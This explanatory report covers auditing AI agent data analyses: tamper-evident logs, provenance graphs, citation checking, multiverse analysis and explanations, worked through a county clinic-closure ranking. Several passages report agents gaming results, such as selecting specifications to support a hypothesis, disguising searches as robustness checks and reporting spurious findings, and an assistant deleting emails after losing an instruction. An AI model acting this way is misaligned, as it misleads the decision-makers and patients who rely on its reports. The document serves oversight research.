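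Article 26 requires councils to keep only the logs "under their control". When a council uses a vendor's online service, the vendor may hold most of the logs. The vendor has its own duty to keep them, but Article 26 doesn't give the council a right to a copy, so the council should secure that right in the contract.

Six months may also be too short. If a lawyer asks for the logs eight months after a refusal, the department might already have deleted them, although it would then have to argue that six months was appropriate to the system's purpose. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. Data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, so an office that wants to keep logs longer needs a reason, and a good one is that someone can still appeal the decision.

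Detailed logs also expose staff to monitoring, as page logs would expose asylum officials. The biometric rule requires the names of those who verified each result. Under Article 26(7), employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system on them at work, but notice does not limit what managers do with the logs. Staff who expect managers to use the logs against them have a reason to do their rough work in tools that keep no logs. An office can reduce this risk by storing names separately from events, giving auditors the key that links them, and barring managers from using the logs in performance reviews.

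The county's ranking is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not require the county to log anything even if it were in the EU.

### Gaps that the 2026 surveys found

Research has not yet produced what an auditor would want. The systems in the trace survey by Wang and colleagues usually do one or two things well, such as recording events or checking claims against sources, and few combine them. Their published descriptions don't establish that the systems protect traces from later editing. The survey also found no common format that covers retrieval, tools, stored notes, claims and final answers together. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to outcome.

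There is no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, because the missing part is unrecorded. There also isn't always one correct lineage to compare it with. Two careful people may disagree about whether the graph should include a passage that the agent read but didn't need, so a system's graph isn't necessarily wrong because it differs from one person's graph.

These findings come from works the researchers selected by starting with 15 and following citations, and no second person coded the works independently. The researchers caution that a system missing from their tables may still exist. *aiAuthZ* and *Agent Flight Recorder* both offer tamper-evident logs, so the gap in such logging seems to be narrowing, at least among prototypes.

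Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing, correcting or discarding it. If the county discovered that its agent had stored a wrong definition of need in March, it would want to find every later analysis that relied on that definition. The research offers the least help with this kind of correction.

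An office can test its logging without waiting for a benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring a log's completeness against a run whose steps are all known. The county's analyst could follow a script that calls for opening five files, running three queries, discarding two, changing one sentence in the draft and having a colleague approve it. Somebody who hasn't seen the script then tries to reconstruct it from the log, and any step they can't find is also missing from the county's real records.

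## Linking each conclusion to its evidence

Suppose the county's log passes that test, and a board member asks what supports the claim that clinic 17 is one of the three least needed. The log runs in order from the analyst's request to the report, so the member has to trace the claim backwards from the report. If the log has a thousand entries, reading them at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, and the member would still have to work out which ones affected clinic 17.

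*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) distinguishes between being able to see what an agent did and being able to audit it. A reviewer usually starts with a claim and wants to know which file contains the evidence, what produced that file and whether anything checked it. A careful person can reconstruct these connections by hand from a log, but longer sessions take more work.

### Where, why and how a figure got there

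Database researchers have studied such backward questions for decades. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, describe three kinds of provenance for a query result. Where-provenance gives the cells from which the query copied a value. Why-provenance gives the witnesses for a result row, where each witness is a set of source records sufficient to produce that row. How-provenance describes how the query combined those records.

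One of their examples is a travel website whose query lists agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours has one record, t₁, in the table of agencies and two boat tours, t₅ and t₆, in the table of tours. The where-provenance of its phone number is the phone cell in t₁. Its row in the result has two witnesses, {t₁, t₅} and {t₁, t₆}, because either tour is enough to put BayTours on the list. The how-provenance is t₁·t₅ + t₁·t₆, where multiplication means the query used two records together and addition separates the alternatives.

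The county's report lists 1,200 visits for clinic 17. The same three questions apply to that figure, but a count depends on all of its records together, so no alternative set of records could support it.

| Kind | Question | Answer for the figure 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Which cell did the value come from? | The report copied it from the ranked table. The table did not copy it from anywhere, because query 4 calculated it |
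| Why | Which records put it there? | The 1,200 visit records that query 4 counted for clinic 17 |
| How | What did the query do with them? | It filtered the visit records, grouped them by clinic and counted each group |

Where-provenance records where a value was copied from, but it doesn't trace a calculated value back to its inputs. *Provenance Traces* (2008) extends it to sums by giving them an empty label. A tool that follows only copied values can therefore confirm that the report matches the table, but it can't check how the table's figures were calculated.

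Why-provenance goes further back, but a witness can be too large to help. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) notes that the entire input database counts as a witness. The county's PROV record, in which the ranking derives from the visit records, is true but unhelpful in the same way. The narrower witness of 1,200 records is more useful, but it contains only records that the query counted, so it omits any that the query wrongly left out. How-provenance in the strict sense has the same limitation, so the reviewer also has to read the query.

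Two queries that always return the same result can have different provenance. The name "BayTours" is in both of the travel website's tables, so its where-provenance depends on which one the programmer chose to copy it from. If two tools give a reviewer different lineage, that is not necessarily a mistake.

### LEDGER's graph of a session

LEDGER extends this kind of backward tracing from one query to a whole agent session. It runs beside the agent and builds a graph in stages:

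1. It copies the transcript and uses fixed rules to sort it into trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results. Each record keeps a link to the original.
2. It groups closely related records into evidence nodes. For example, a command and its output become one node. Files, tables and plots get their own nodes.
3. It groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases of the task, such as inspecting data, validating a result or making a claim.
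4. It connects the nodes with six types of link.

In the clinic analysis, the links might look like this:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| frames | The analyst's request frames the whole analysis |
| uses | Query 4 uses the visit records |
| produces | Query 4 produces the ranked table |
| informs | The result of query 3 informs query 4 |
| checked_by | None, because the agent never checked the ranked table |
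| supports | The ranked table supports the claim that clinic 17 is among the least needed |

In a few minutes, a reviewer can follow the "supports" link from the claim back to the ranked table, follow the "produces" link from the table back to query 4, and read the query in the trace record. The reviewer can also see from the missing "checked_by" link that no check was recorded.

The records deserve more trust than the graph because software captures the records, while a language model decides how to group them and infers the links. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so their interface keeps the original records available.

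Links labeled "supports" deserve the most doubt. The trace survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it, since a tool's output can lead to a decision without justifying it. The ranked table certainly influenced the claim about clinic 17, but it supports that claim only if few visits mean little need. When a model labels the link "supports", the label treats that assumption as true instead of leaving it for the reader to judge.

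The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies by its developers. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing. The graph connected the final report to the failed run, the repair and the successful rerun. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. The agent's closing message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed two runs and which behaviour each had tested.

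These examples show that the graph can represent a session usefully. But Kim and colleagues did not run a controlled test, so nobody knows whether reviewers find more errors, or find them faster, with the graph than with a searchable log. Someone could plant errors in several sessions, give half the reviewers the graph and the other half the log, and count the errors each group finds.

### The fault in the clinic ranking

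The reviewer who opens query 4 finds that it begins with a cleaning step that removes every visit record without a postcode. The step removed 9,600 records, 1,800 of them from clinic 17.

| | Visit records | Without a postcode | Share removed | Visits counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 17 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Other 39 clinics | 117,000 | 7,800 | 7% | 109,200 |
| All clinics | 120,000 | 9,600 | 8% | 110,400 |

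Clinic 17 had 3,000 visits, exactly the average for the 40 clinics. It came second from bottom because the agent ignored most of them.

Removing incomplete records is a common way to clean data, and every calculation after that step was correct. Removing records without postcodes would have been reasonable in a study of how far patients travel, but counting visits does not require postcodes. By removing those records, the agent in effect decided that visits by people without a recorded postcode were no evidence of need. It made this judgement about whose visits matter in a step that most readers would consider routine.

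The visit records don't show why so many postcodes were missing at clinic 17. The reception staff may not have asked for them, or the clinic may treat many people with no fixed address. In the second case, the filter removed some of the patients who would find it hardest to go elsewhere.

The analyst could have found the problem without special software by adding up the 40 counts in the ranked table. They total 110,400, which is 9,600 fewer than the number of records the analyst supplied. The next step would be to break the loss down by clinic, because the overall loss of 8% looks tolerable but hides the 60% loss at clinic 17.

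In LEDGER's air-quality example, the user asked for the number of rows and the share of missing values in each column, whereas the county's analyst asked only which clinics were least needed. A standing instruction to report how many records each step removed from each group being compared would have exposed the fault to the analyst before the board met.

### Lists of assumptions in generated code

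A reviewer who can't read database code could ask a model to list the assumptions in it. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) presents a system that does this for particle physics. One model writes the analysis code. A second, the tracer, describes how the code implements each item in the user's request. A third, the critique, compares that description with the request and reports mismatches and hidden assumptions.

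One of their tests closely resembles the clinic fault. The request specified a range of masses for a plot, and in nine of ten runs the generated code also used that range to discard events. Those nine runs kept 1,205 events and the other kept 1,777, so trusting the majority would have meant choosing the wrong count. Neither the tracer nor the critique exposed the filter in any of the nine runs.

The tracer did much better on a requirement in the request. When the code used the wrong particle jet for a measurement, the tracer exposed the error in all eight affected runs, though the critique flagged it in only one. The difference is probably because the tracer works from the request, which has no item corresponding to a filter that nobody requested. For an audit, it would be better to start from the code and list every line that removes records, with the number removed. Ordinary software can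 do much of this for database queries.

Hammad and Nojiri also tried having a model ask about ambiguities before any code was written. Over 70 runs it raised 208 issues, of which 47 concerned choices the request had left open and 143 concerned choices it had already settled. That is about three questions per run, most of them unnecessary, and an analyst who keeps getting them will soon stop reading them.

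These tests used small models that can run on local hardware, and the strongest current models may do better. But a larger model from the same family added the unrequested filter in all ten runs, so more capability does not necessarily solve the problem.

### Links for individual sentences

Much of an agent's report is prose, which has no underlying query for a reader to open. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) infers links for prose from similarity of meaning. It compares each sentence the agent writes with passages in everything the agent was given, including the user's prompt, web pages and stored notes. It links the sentence to the most similar passage with a percentage confidence score, and assigns the remaining percentage to the model's own knowledge. For example, a sentence might get 72% for the user's prompt and 28% for the model.

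Those percentages are less precise than they look. The system identified the right type of source (the prompt, the web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model had written them. In longer sessions assembled from the same material, accuracy was 55% to 63%. Hou and colleagues also found that the confidence scores did not help identify the correct source. The reference labels, which a language model helped to produce, covered only 71 sentences, all in Chinese.

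A high similarity score also doesn't show that a source supports a sentence. "Clinic 17 had 1,200 visits" is very similar to "Clinic 17 had 3,000 visits", so a high score could link the report to a source that contradicts it. At this level of accuracy, the links can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but they are not evidence that a sentence is true.

The system may be more useful for finding lost instructions. Hou and colleagues cite a publicly reported incident in which an AI assistant deleted business emails after losing the instruction "do not delete" during compaction, when its earlier context was shortened. LMLineage treats each compaction as an event with its own inputs and outputs, so a reviewer can check whether an instruction in the input is missing from the output. If the county's analyst had told the agent to count incomplete records, this check would help show whether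 the agent still had that instruction when it wrote query 4.

The system can also shorten the context more selectively, by replacing only documents that no recent sentence has drawn on and keeping the user's instructions word for word. In ten simulated sessions, it never removed a document that was still in use, but it identified only 30% of the outdated ones. Keeping an unnecessary document is a less serious error than losing an instruction, because it wastes some computing time, while a lost instruction can lead to someone losing their email.

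### Citations that do not support the claim

Most readers will never see a lineage graph. They get a citation instead, and can easily mistake a working link to a relevant page for evidence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them.

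More searching lowered the share of claims that were supported. As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed just as relevant, so a reader would not have noticed the decline.

The true figures may be somewhat better. A language model judged whether the sources supported each claim and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The researchers also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which may be more than it was meant to cover. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the 14.

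A test of more recent models suggests that copying errors are no longer the main problem with numbers. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) checked figures that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had taken from American company filings. Between 95% and 99% of the figures they could score matched the source or followed correctly from it. However, some matching figures referred to the wrong thing. When asked how many shares in a games company the Point72 group of investment firms held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which the filings give as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

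On questions about the total holding of a group of firms, only 42% to 48% of the scored figures referred to what the answer claimed. In half of the errors where the number was correct but its meaning was wrong, the answer gave one firm's holding as the group's total. The rates are uncertain because they are based on nine groups of firms, and the agents sometimes lacked the evidence they needed because they could retrieve only a limited number of passages.

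Zhu and colleagues call this kind of error "right number, wrong account". The clinic's 1,200 is an example because it is a correct count of visits with a recorded postcode, but the report presents it as a count of all visits. A citation to the ranked table would be accurate, and a checker who compared the report's number with the table would approve it. To catch the error, the checker has to write down what the report calls the number and what the query counted, then compare the two.

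When several AI agents work on a report, errors can enter at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three systems that produce research reports, comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. In one of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final reports introduced 85% of the errors in them. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

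Agents that summarised one document at a time did far better, with error rates of 1% and 15% in two of the systems. The AI-Q agent that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. The systems used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. Another model judged the errors and agreed with human labels on 76% of a small sample. Even so, the county's analyst would be wise to have the agent summarise each complaint separately and keep the original letters available when it combines the summaries. Hirsch and colleagues made a similar change, giving the final agent extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes and telling it not to use uncited information. The share of claims supported by the sources cited for them rose by about 5%.

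*ProvenAI* (2026) notes that passages an agent retrieved but did not cite can also influence its answer. A reviewer who checks only the cited passages could therefore miss a misleading document.

Citations cannot reveal an omission either, because each one is attached to something the writer included. Every sentence in the complaints summary could have an accurate citation even if the summary left out the six patients who have no bus to another clinic. Checking all the citations would give the board false confidence in that summary.

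Finding omissions requires tracing from sources to results. *Proof-of-Retention* describes forward queries, which find every result that a source record contributed to. A forward query on the visit records would show that 9,600 of them contributed to no clinic's count. A forward query on the complaints would list the letters that no sentence in the summary draws on, which the analyst should read first. The database can establish these links exactly for the visit records, but a model would have to infer them for the letters, so the analyst should also read a few of the letters that the summary supposedly used.

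## Checking whether another sound analysis would disagree

A forward query can find the visit records that the agent dropped, and the analyst can then correct the count. The corrected record would still describe only one specification, which is a complete set of choices about which data to keep and which measures, model and test to use. Another analyst could start from the same records, make different but equally defensible choices, and get a different list of clinics to close. Even a complete and accurate log would not show this, because it contains only what the first analyst and the agent did.

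### Human teams with the same data

An analyst chooses among reasonable options at each step, often after looking at the data, and readers see only the options chosen. In 2013, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". Even an analyst who runs a single test can mislead readers, because different data might have prompted a different test.

Researchers later measured the problem by giving many teams the same data and question. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found a statistically significant bias (one that chance alone would seldom produce) and nine did not. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Few organisations could check their own analyses this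 way, since a similar study with 164 finance teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

### AI analysts with the same data

AI agents are much cheaper. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three datasets, including the football one. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to be estimated, so that agents could not disagree merely by answering different questions. The agents used four models and five personas, ranging from a sceptic to an analyst told to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor read the transcripts and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

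The runs that passed the audit still disagreed, in one dataset even about the direction of the effect. Depending on the dataset, the most determined persona declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the sceptic did. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs by the two personas told to look for support, compared with just over a fifth of the other runs. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

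The choice of measure can affect a result more than anything else. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about how an American stock market fund had traded between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the answers. Both results can be correct because the share price rose, but a reader told only that "trading volume grew" would not know that the number of shares traded fell.

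The model also influenced which measures the agents chose. When testing market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, and every agent running Claude Opus used another. An office's choice of model may therefore determine its method without the office knowing.

Gao and Xiao also tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports produced agreement within some groups, but largely through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached this way is little evidence of which measure is better.

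Results can vary even when nobody changes the model or the request. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task much like the county's. The models had to combine 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, and test whether departments that made more appointments had higher reappointment rates. Cui and Alexander ran each of 48 configurations ten times. Identical settings sometimes gave different results, even at a temperature of zero.

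Most of the differences came from how the code prepared the data, such as how it sorted records or treated a missing department name. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. The models could not run their code and correct it, so today's agents may behave differently on the same task.

### Steering an agent towards an answer

Random variation favours no particular answer, but a user who wants one can push an agent towards it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), the push was only a paragraph stating a belief. Agents with opposing beliefs studied four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

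After the first round, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. On the immigration question, it reached 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link with attitudes to welfare.

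Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question and found that a stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect from belief alone. Miao and colleagues may have found a different result because they made each agent search through 100 models and report just one, which gave a belief many opportunities to influence the result.

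An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though the estimates barely changed. The agents had omitted the rule for deciding how many significant estimates count as support. A reviewer who reran the agents' code could have confirmed every number and still missed this problem.

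Even the newest models can report effects that don't exist. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026) created datasets with no real effects and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test should report a significant effect in such data about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the worst of the four agents 98%. The agents sometimes corrected for running several tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen the tests after seeing the data.

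A search for the desired answer can look like good work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes nudging agents to look for specifications that recovered published results. The agents presented the search as a robustness check, and their measured accuracy did not fall. The accuracy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 62% to 74%.

This also happens at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse trials of product changes. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another wanted a valid reason to remove a date that kept the result from being significant. The agent suggested such techniques in a number of sessions, though the paper doesn't report how often. Tested code, rather than the language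 model, calculates the figures this agent reports, so each figure could be correct even when the choice of dates was wrong.

### A clean log of the favoured run

An agent run in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An analyst could run an agent 20 times for about $34, keep the run with the most convenient answer and file only that run's log. The log would be complete and accurate, with an intact hash chain and every figure linked to its source, but it would not show the other 19 runs, which have their own logs.

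Reading the report more carefully may not help either. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check 160 reported analyses for major errors of method, and 137 (86%) passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of them, three to each analysis, and 31 (78%) passed with a majority of their reviewers. The AI reviewer passed analyses from opposing personas at similar rates, so the disagreement did not come from one side doing worse work.

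The human reviewers also disagreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so whether an analysis passes can depend heavily on who reviews it. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, much like the description in a published paper, so they could not have known what the agent had tried and rejected.

An office might instead give its reviewers a checklist of analytical choices, but it is hard to know which choices to include. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) extracted the choices from the code of 223 analyses of the football data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. They found 317 points at which analyses could diverge. Only 17 were pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and those that did were genuinely split.

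Of the most common decision points, 60% had no counterpart in the fixed list that Bertran and colleagues used. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were in the code but not in the written report. These figures come from one dataset, and in one comparison the share of unreported decisions roughly doubled when a different model was used to read the analyses. Still, they are some reason to build the checklist from the code. The county's officials would probably have listed the definition of need and the number of years, but they might well have left out the treatment of missing postcodes.

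### Remedies and their limits

Daley and colleagues want product launch decisions to rest on measures, success criteria and a duration set before the experiment begins. The county could likewise write down its measure of need, the years to include and its rules for excluding records before the agent opens the data, so that anyone could see whether these choices changed later.

Agents do not always keep to a plan, however. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, every Claude Code run fitted more models than its own plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. A plan can also commit the analysis to a mistake, since a rule such as "remove incomplete records" can look harmless before anyone sees its effect on clinic 17. Gunsilius and colleagues also point out that specifying everything in advance gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. A sensible compromise is to let the agent explore,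 label what it finds as exploratory, and record the date and reason for any change to the plan.

**A record of every run.** The county's system could number each session that opens the visit records, and the report to the board could give the total. The vendor's bill would provide a separate count. Bertran and colleagues also want analysts to disclose their exact prompts, which would show whether anyone had asked the AI to argue for closing a clinic. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or dates and for exclusions added after the results came in. None of this would catch an analyst who copied the data into a personal account.

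**Repeated runs and a second model.** Cui and Alexander recommend repeating an analysis several times and using models from at least two providers. The runs must be isolated from one another, because some agents in Gao and Xiao's early trials found and copied other agents' work. Disagreement between runs is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same type of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this.

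A second model can suggest choices that the first one missed, but it cannot settle which choices are right. Gao and Xiao had another company's model repeat their assessments of ten published papers, and it reached the same overall verdict on six. On three others, the assessments differed over which significance test should count. On the tenth, the second model did not include an adjustment that the first had made everywhere, so it rated the paper's result as much more robust.

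**Replaying the agent.** Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for results that an agent may have chosen because they looked good. They run the agent again on many random subsets of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. The corrected result is

p* = p × P(chosen | looks at least as good) / P(chosen)

Here p is the reported p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. The fraction is how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks at least as strong as the reported one, divided by how often it picks that analysis overall. If the agent picks it twice as often when the result looks that strong as it does overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the usual 5% threshold. In simulations, this adjustment brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

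The method needs many paid runs, and it assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately. It also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results, so it does not correct for users who do, like those at Meta. The county's ranking has no p-value, so the county could not apply the formula to it. It could still rerun the agent on random halves of the visit records and see whether the agent changed its measure.

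An office can calculate the result for every combination of defensible analysis choices and report the range, instead of relying on whatever a few runs happen to try. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the options, another rejects the unsound ones before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code.

For the ten published papers, the system produced 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 per paper. The share of estimates that kept the direction and significance of a published result ranged from zero to 78%. In one paper, all 216 specifications agreed on the direction, but the typical effect was about half the published size. Five of the papers made an explicit claim about robustness that their own data did not support.

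The range of estimates from sound analyses can be much wider than ordinary statistical uncertainty suggests. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed review. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", which measures how extreme a result is among the specifications that somebody could have reported. The m-value depends on which agents, personas and prompts produced those specifications, so an office that reports one should also report how it got the comparison set.

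### Twelve rankings of clinic 17

The county's problem is small enough to work through in a spreadsheet. Suppose the 120,000 visit records cover one year and the county also has records for the previous two years. The analyst can keep or drop records without a postcode, use one or three years of data, and measure need by visits, visits per registered patient, or distance to the next clinic. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications. The table shows clinic 17's rank among the 40 clinics, where 1 is the least needed.

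| Measure of need | Records without a postcode | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Dropped | **2nd** | **3rd** |
| Visits | Kept | 21st | 19th |
| Visits per registered patient | Dropped | **1st** | **2nd** |
| Visits per registered patient | Kept | 24th | 22nd |
| Distance to the next clinic | Dropped | 31st | 31st |
| Distance to the next clinic | Kept | 31st | 31st |

Clinic 17 falls in the bottom three in 4 of the 12 specifications. All four drop the records without a postcode and use a measure based on visits. An analyst who wanted to close the clinic could truthfully tell the board that the result held for both visit measures and for one or three years of data. That would sound like a thorough check, but it would cover only specifications that drop the records without a postcode, and the clinic is never in the bottom three when those records are kept.

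The fraction 4 out of 12 depends on which specifications are listed, so it is not a one-in-three chance that the clinic is among the least needed. The distance between two clinics does not depend on visit records, so the last four results are one result repeated, and counting it once gives 4 out of 9. A visit can be counted without a postcode, so a reviewer could also reasonably reject the four specifications that put clinic 17 in the bottom three, leaving none that do. The board needs to hear about the pattern in the results, because it does not depend on how the list is drawn up.

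The analyst could put this in the board's papers:

> Clinic 17 is among the three least needed only if we leave out visits with no recorded postcode. Leaving them out removes 60% of the clinic's visits in the latest year, and we see no good reason to do that. When we count those visits, the clinic ranks near the middle on both visit measures. By distance to the next clinic, it is the tenth most needed of the 40. After finding this problem, we chose and compared 12 combinations of data and measures. The appendix gives all the results. We have not measured how ill the patients are. The board must decide how much weight to give to distance and to visits.

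The analyst chose the 12 combinations after the first result, and the note discloses this because a list drawn up at that point can be as selective as a single run. The note also returns the choice of measure to the board, since extra runs cannot determine whether a busy clinic matters more than a remote one.

The board still has to close three clinics, so taking clinic 17 off the list puts another clinic on it. The analyst should give the board all 12 positions for every clinic that appears in the bottom three at least once. Otherwise the replacement will have been checked less than clinic 17.

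## Explaining the analysis to those who rely on it or are affected

The analyst's note gives board members enough information to debate clinic 17. An auditor checking the 12 rankings would need far more detail, and a patient whose clinic might close would need a more direct explanation. A language model can write a fluent explanation for each of them, but fluency isn't evidence that the explanation accurately reflects the analysis.

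### What each reader needs

A reviewer needs to be able to repeat the steps of an analysis, which requires the saved data, the query, the number of records each step removed, and the link from each claim to its evidence. A written explanation can help the reviewer find the right step, but it can't replace these records.

A decision-maker needs to know an analysis's assumptions, how uncertain it is and what would change its conclusion. *AI Triage in Primary Care* considers software that helps family doctors decide which patients are urgent. It recommends that the software give a short list of the main reasons for escalating a case, indicate uncertainty, and prompt the doctor to step in on risky borderline cases. It also warns against giving inconsistent reasons for nearly identical patients.

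A person affected by the decision needs to know the reasons for it and the facts behind them, in a form they can dispute. A patient of clinic 17 won't care about the model's temperature setting, but may be able to dispute a claim about how busy the clinic is because they know the waiting room is always full.

Developers don't always write explanations for the people who rely on them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI image analysis. They note that AI experts often want transparency and traceability, while clinicians want help making decisions and keeping patients safe. They also excluded 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

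### Code, attributions and counterfactuals

The most faithful explanation of a calculated figure is the code that calculated it. Query 4 produced the clinic ranking, so anyone who can read the query can see how the ranking was calculated without the agent's account. But few board members could read the query, and it doesn't show why the agent dropped records without a postcode.

Code is less informative when the analysis uses a trained statistical model, which may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody wrote down. Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula:

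φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S, and φᵢ is input i's share. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. In effect, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much adding input i changes the prediction.

Suppose a model gave each clinic a "need score" based on its visits and its distance from the next clinic. For clinic 17, it might produce these scores:

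| Inputs available | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Visits only | 40 |
| Distance only | 60 |
| Both | 44 |

If visits come first, they lower the score by 10, from 50 to 40. If they come second, they lower it by 16, from 60 to 44, so their average effect is −13. Distance raises the score by 10 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, an average of +7. The two averages add up to −6, the difference between the starting score of 50 and the final score of 44.

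The board would learn that a low number of visits lowered the clinic's score by 13 points. That would be an accurate account of the model, but it assumes that the figure of 1,200 visits is correct. Attributions explain what a model did with its inputs, so they can't show that an earlier step had discarded 60% of the clinic's records.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different result. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define it as

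x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the original input, f(x) is the model's answer, and d measures how far the new input x′ is from the original. If the fourth-lowest clinic had 1,650 counted visits, clinic 17 would have left the bottom three with 1,651. That is easy to understand and to check. But there are usually many possible counterfactuals, and whoever picks one also picks what the reader will think about. "The clinic would have ranked 21st if we had counted every visit" is at least as true and far more useful.

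Kalyvas and colleagues asked language models to write their own counterfactuals, rather than using software to find them by trying different inputs. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited version. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When the researchers had a model identify its key reasons before editing, the edits matched human reasons more closely. The explanations therefore looked better, but they were less faithful because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

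The easiest explanation to get is the model's own written reasoning. Many models generate a "chain of thought" before they answer, and any of them will write a justification afterwards if asked. Users may not see the original reasoning, however. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it.

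### How often written reasoning leaves out a cause

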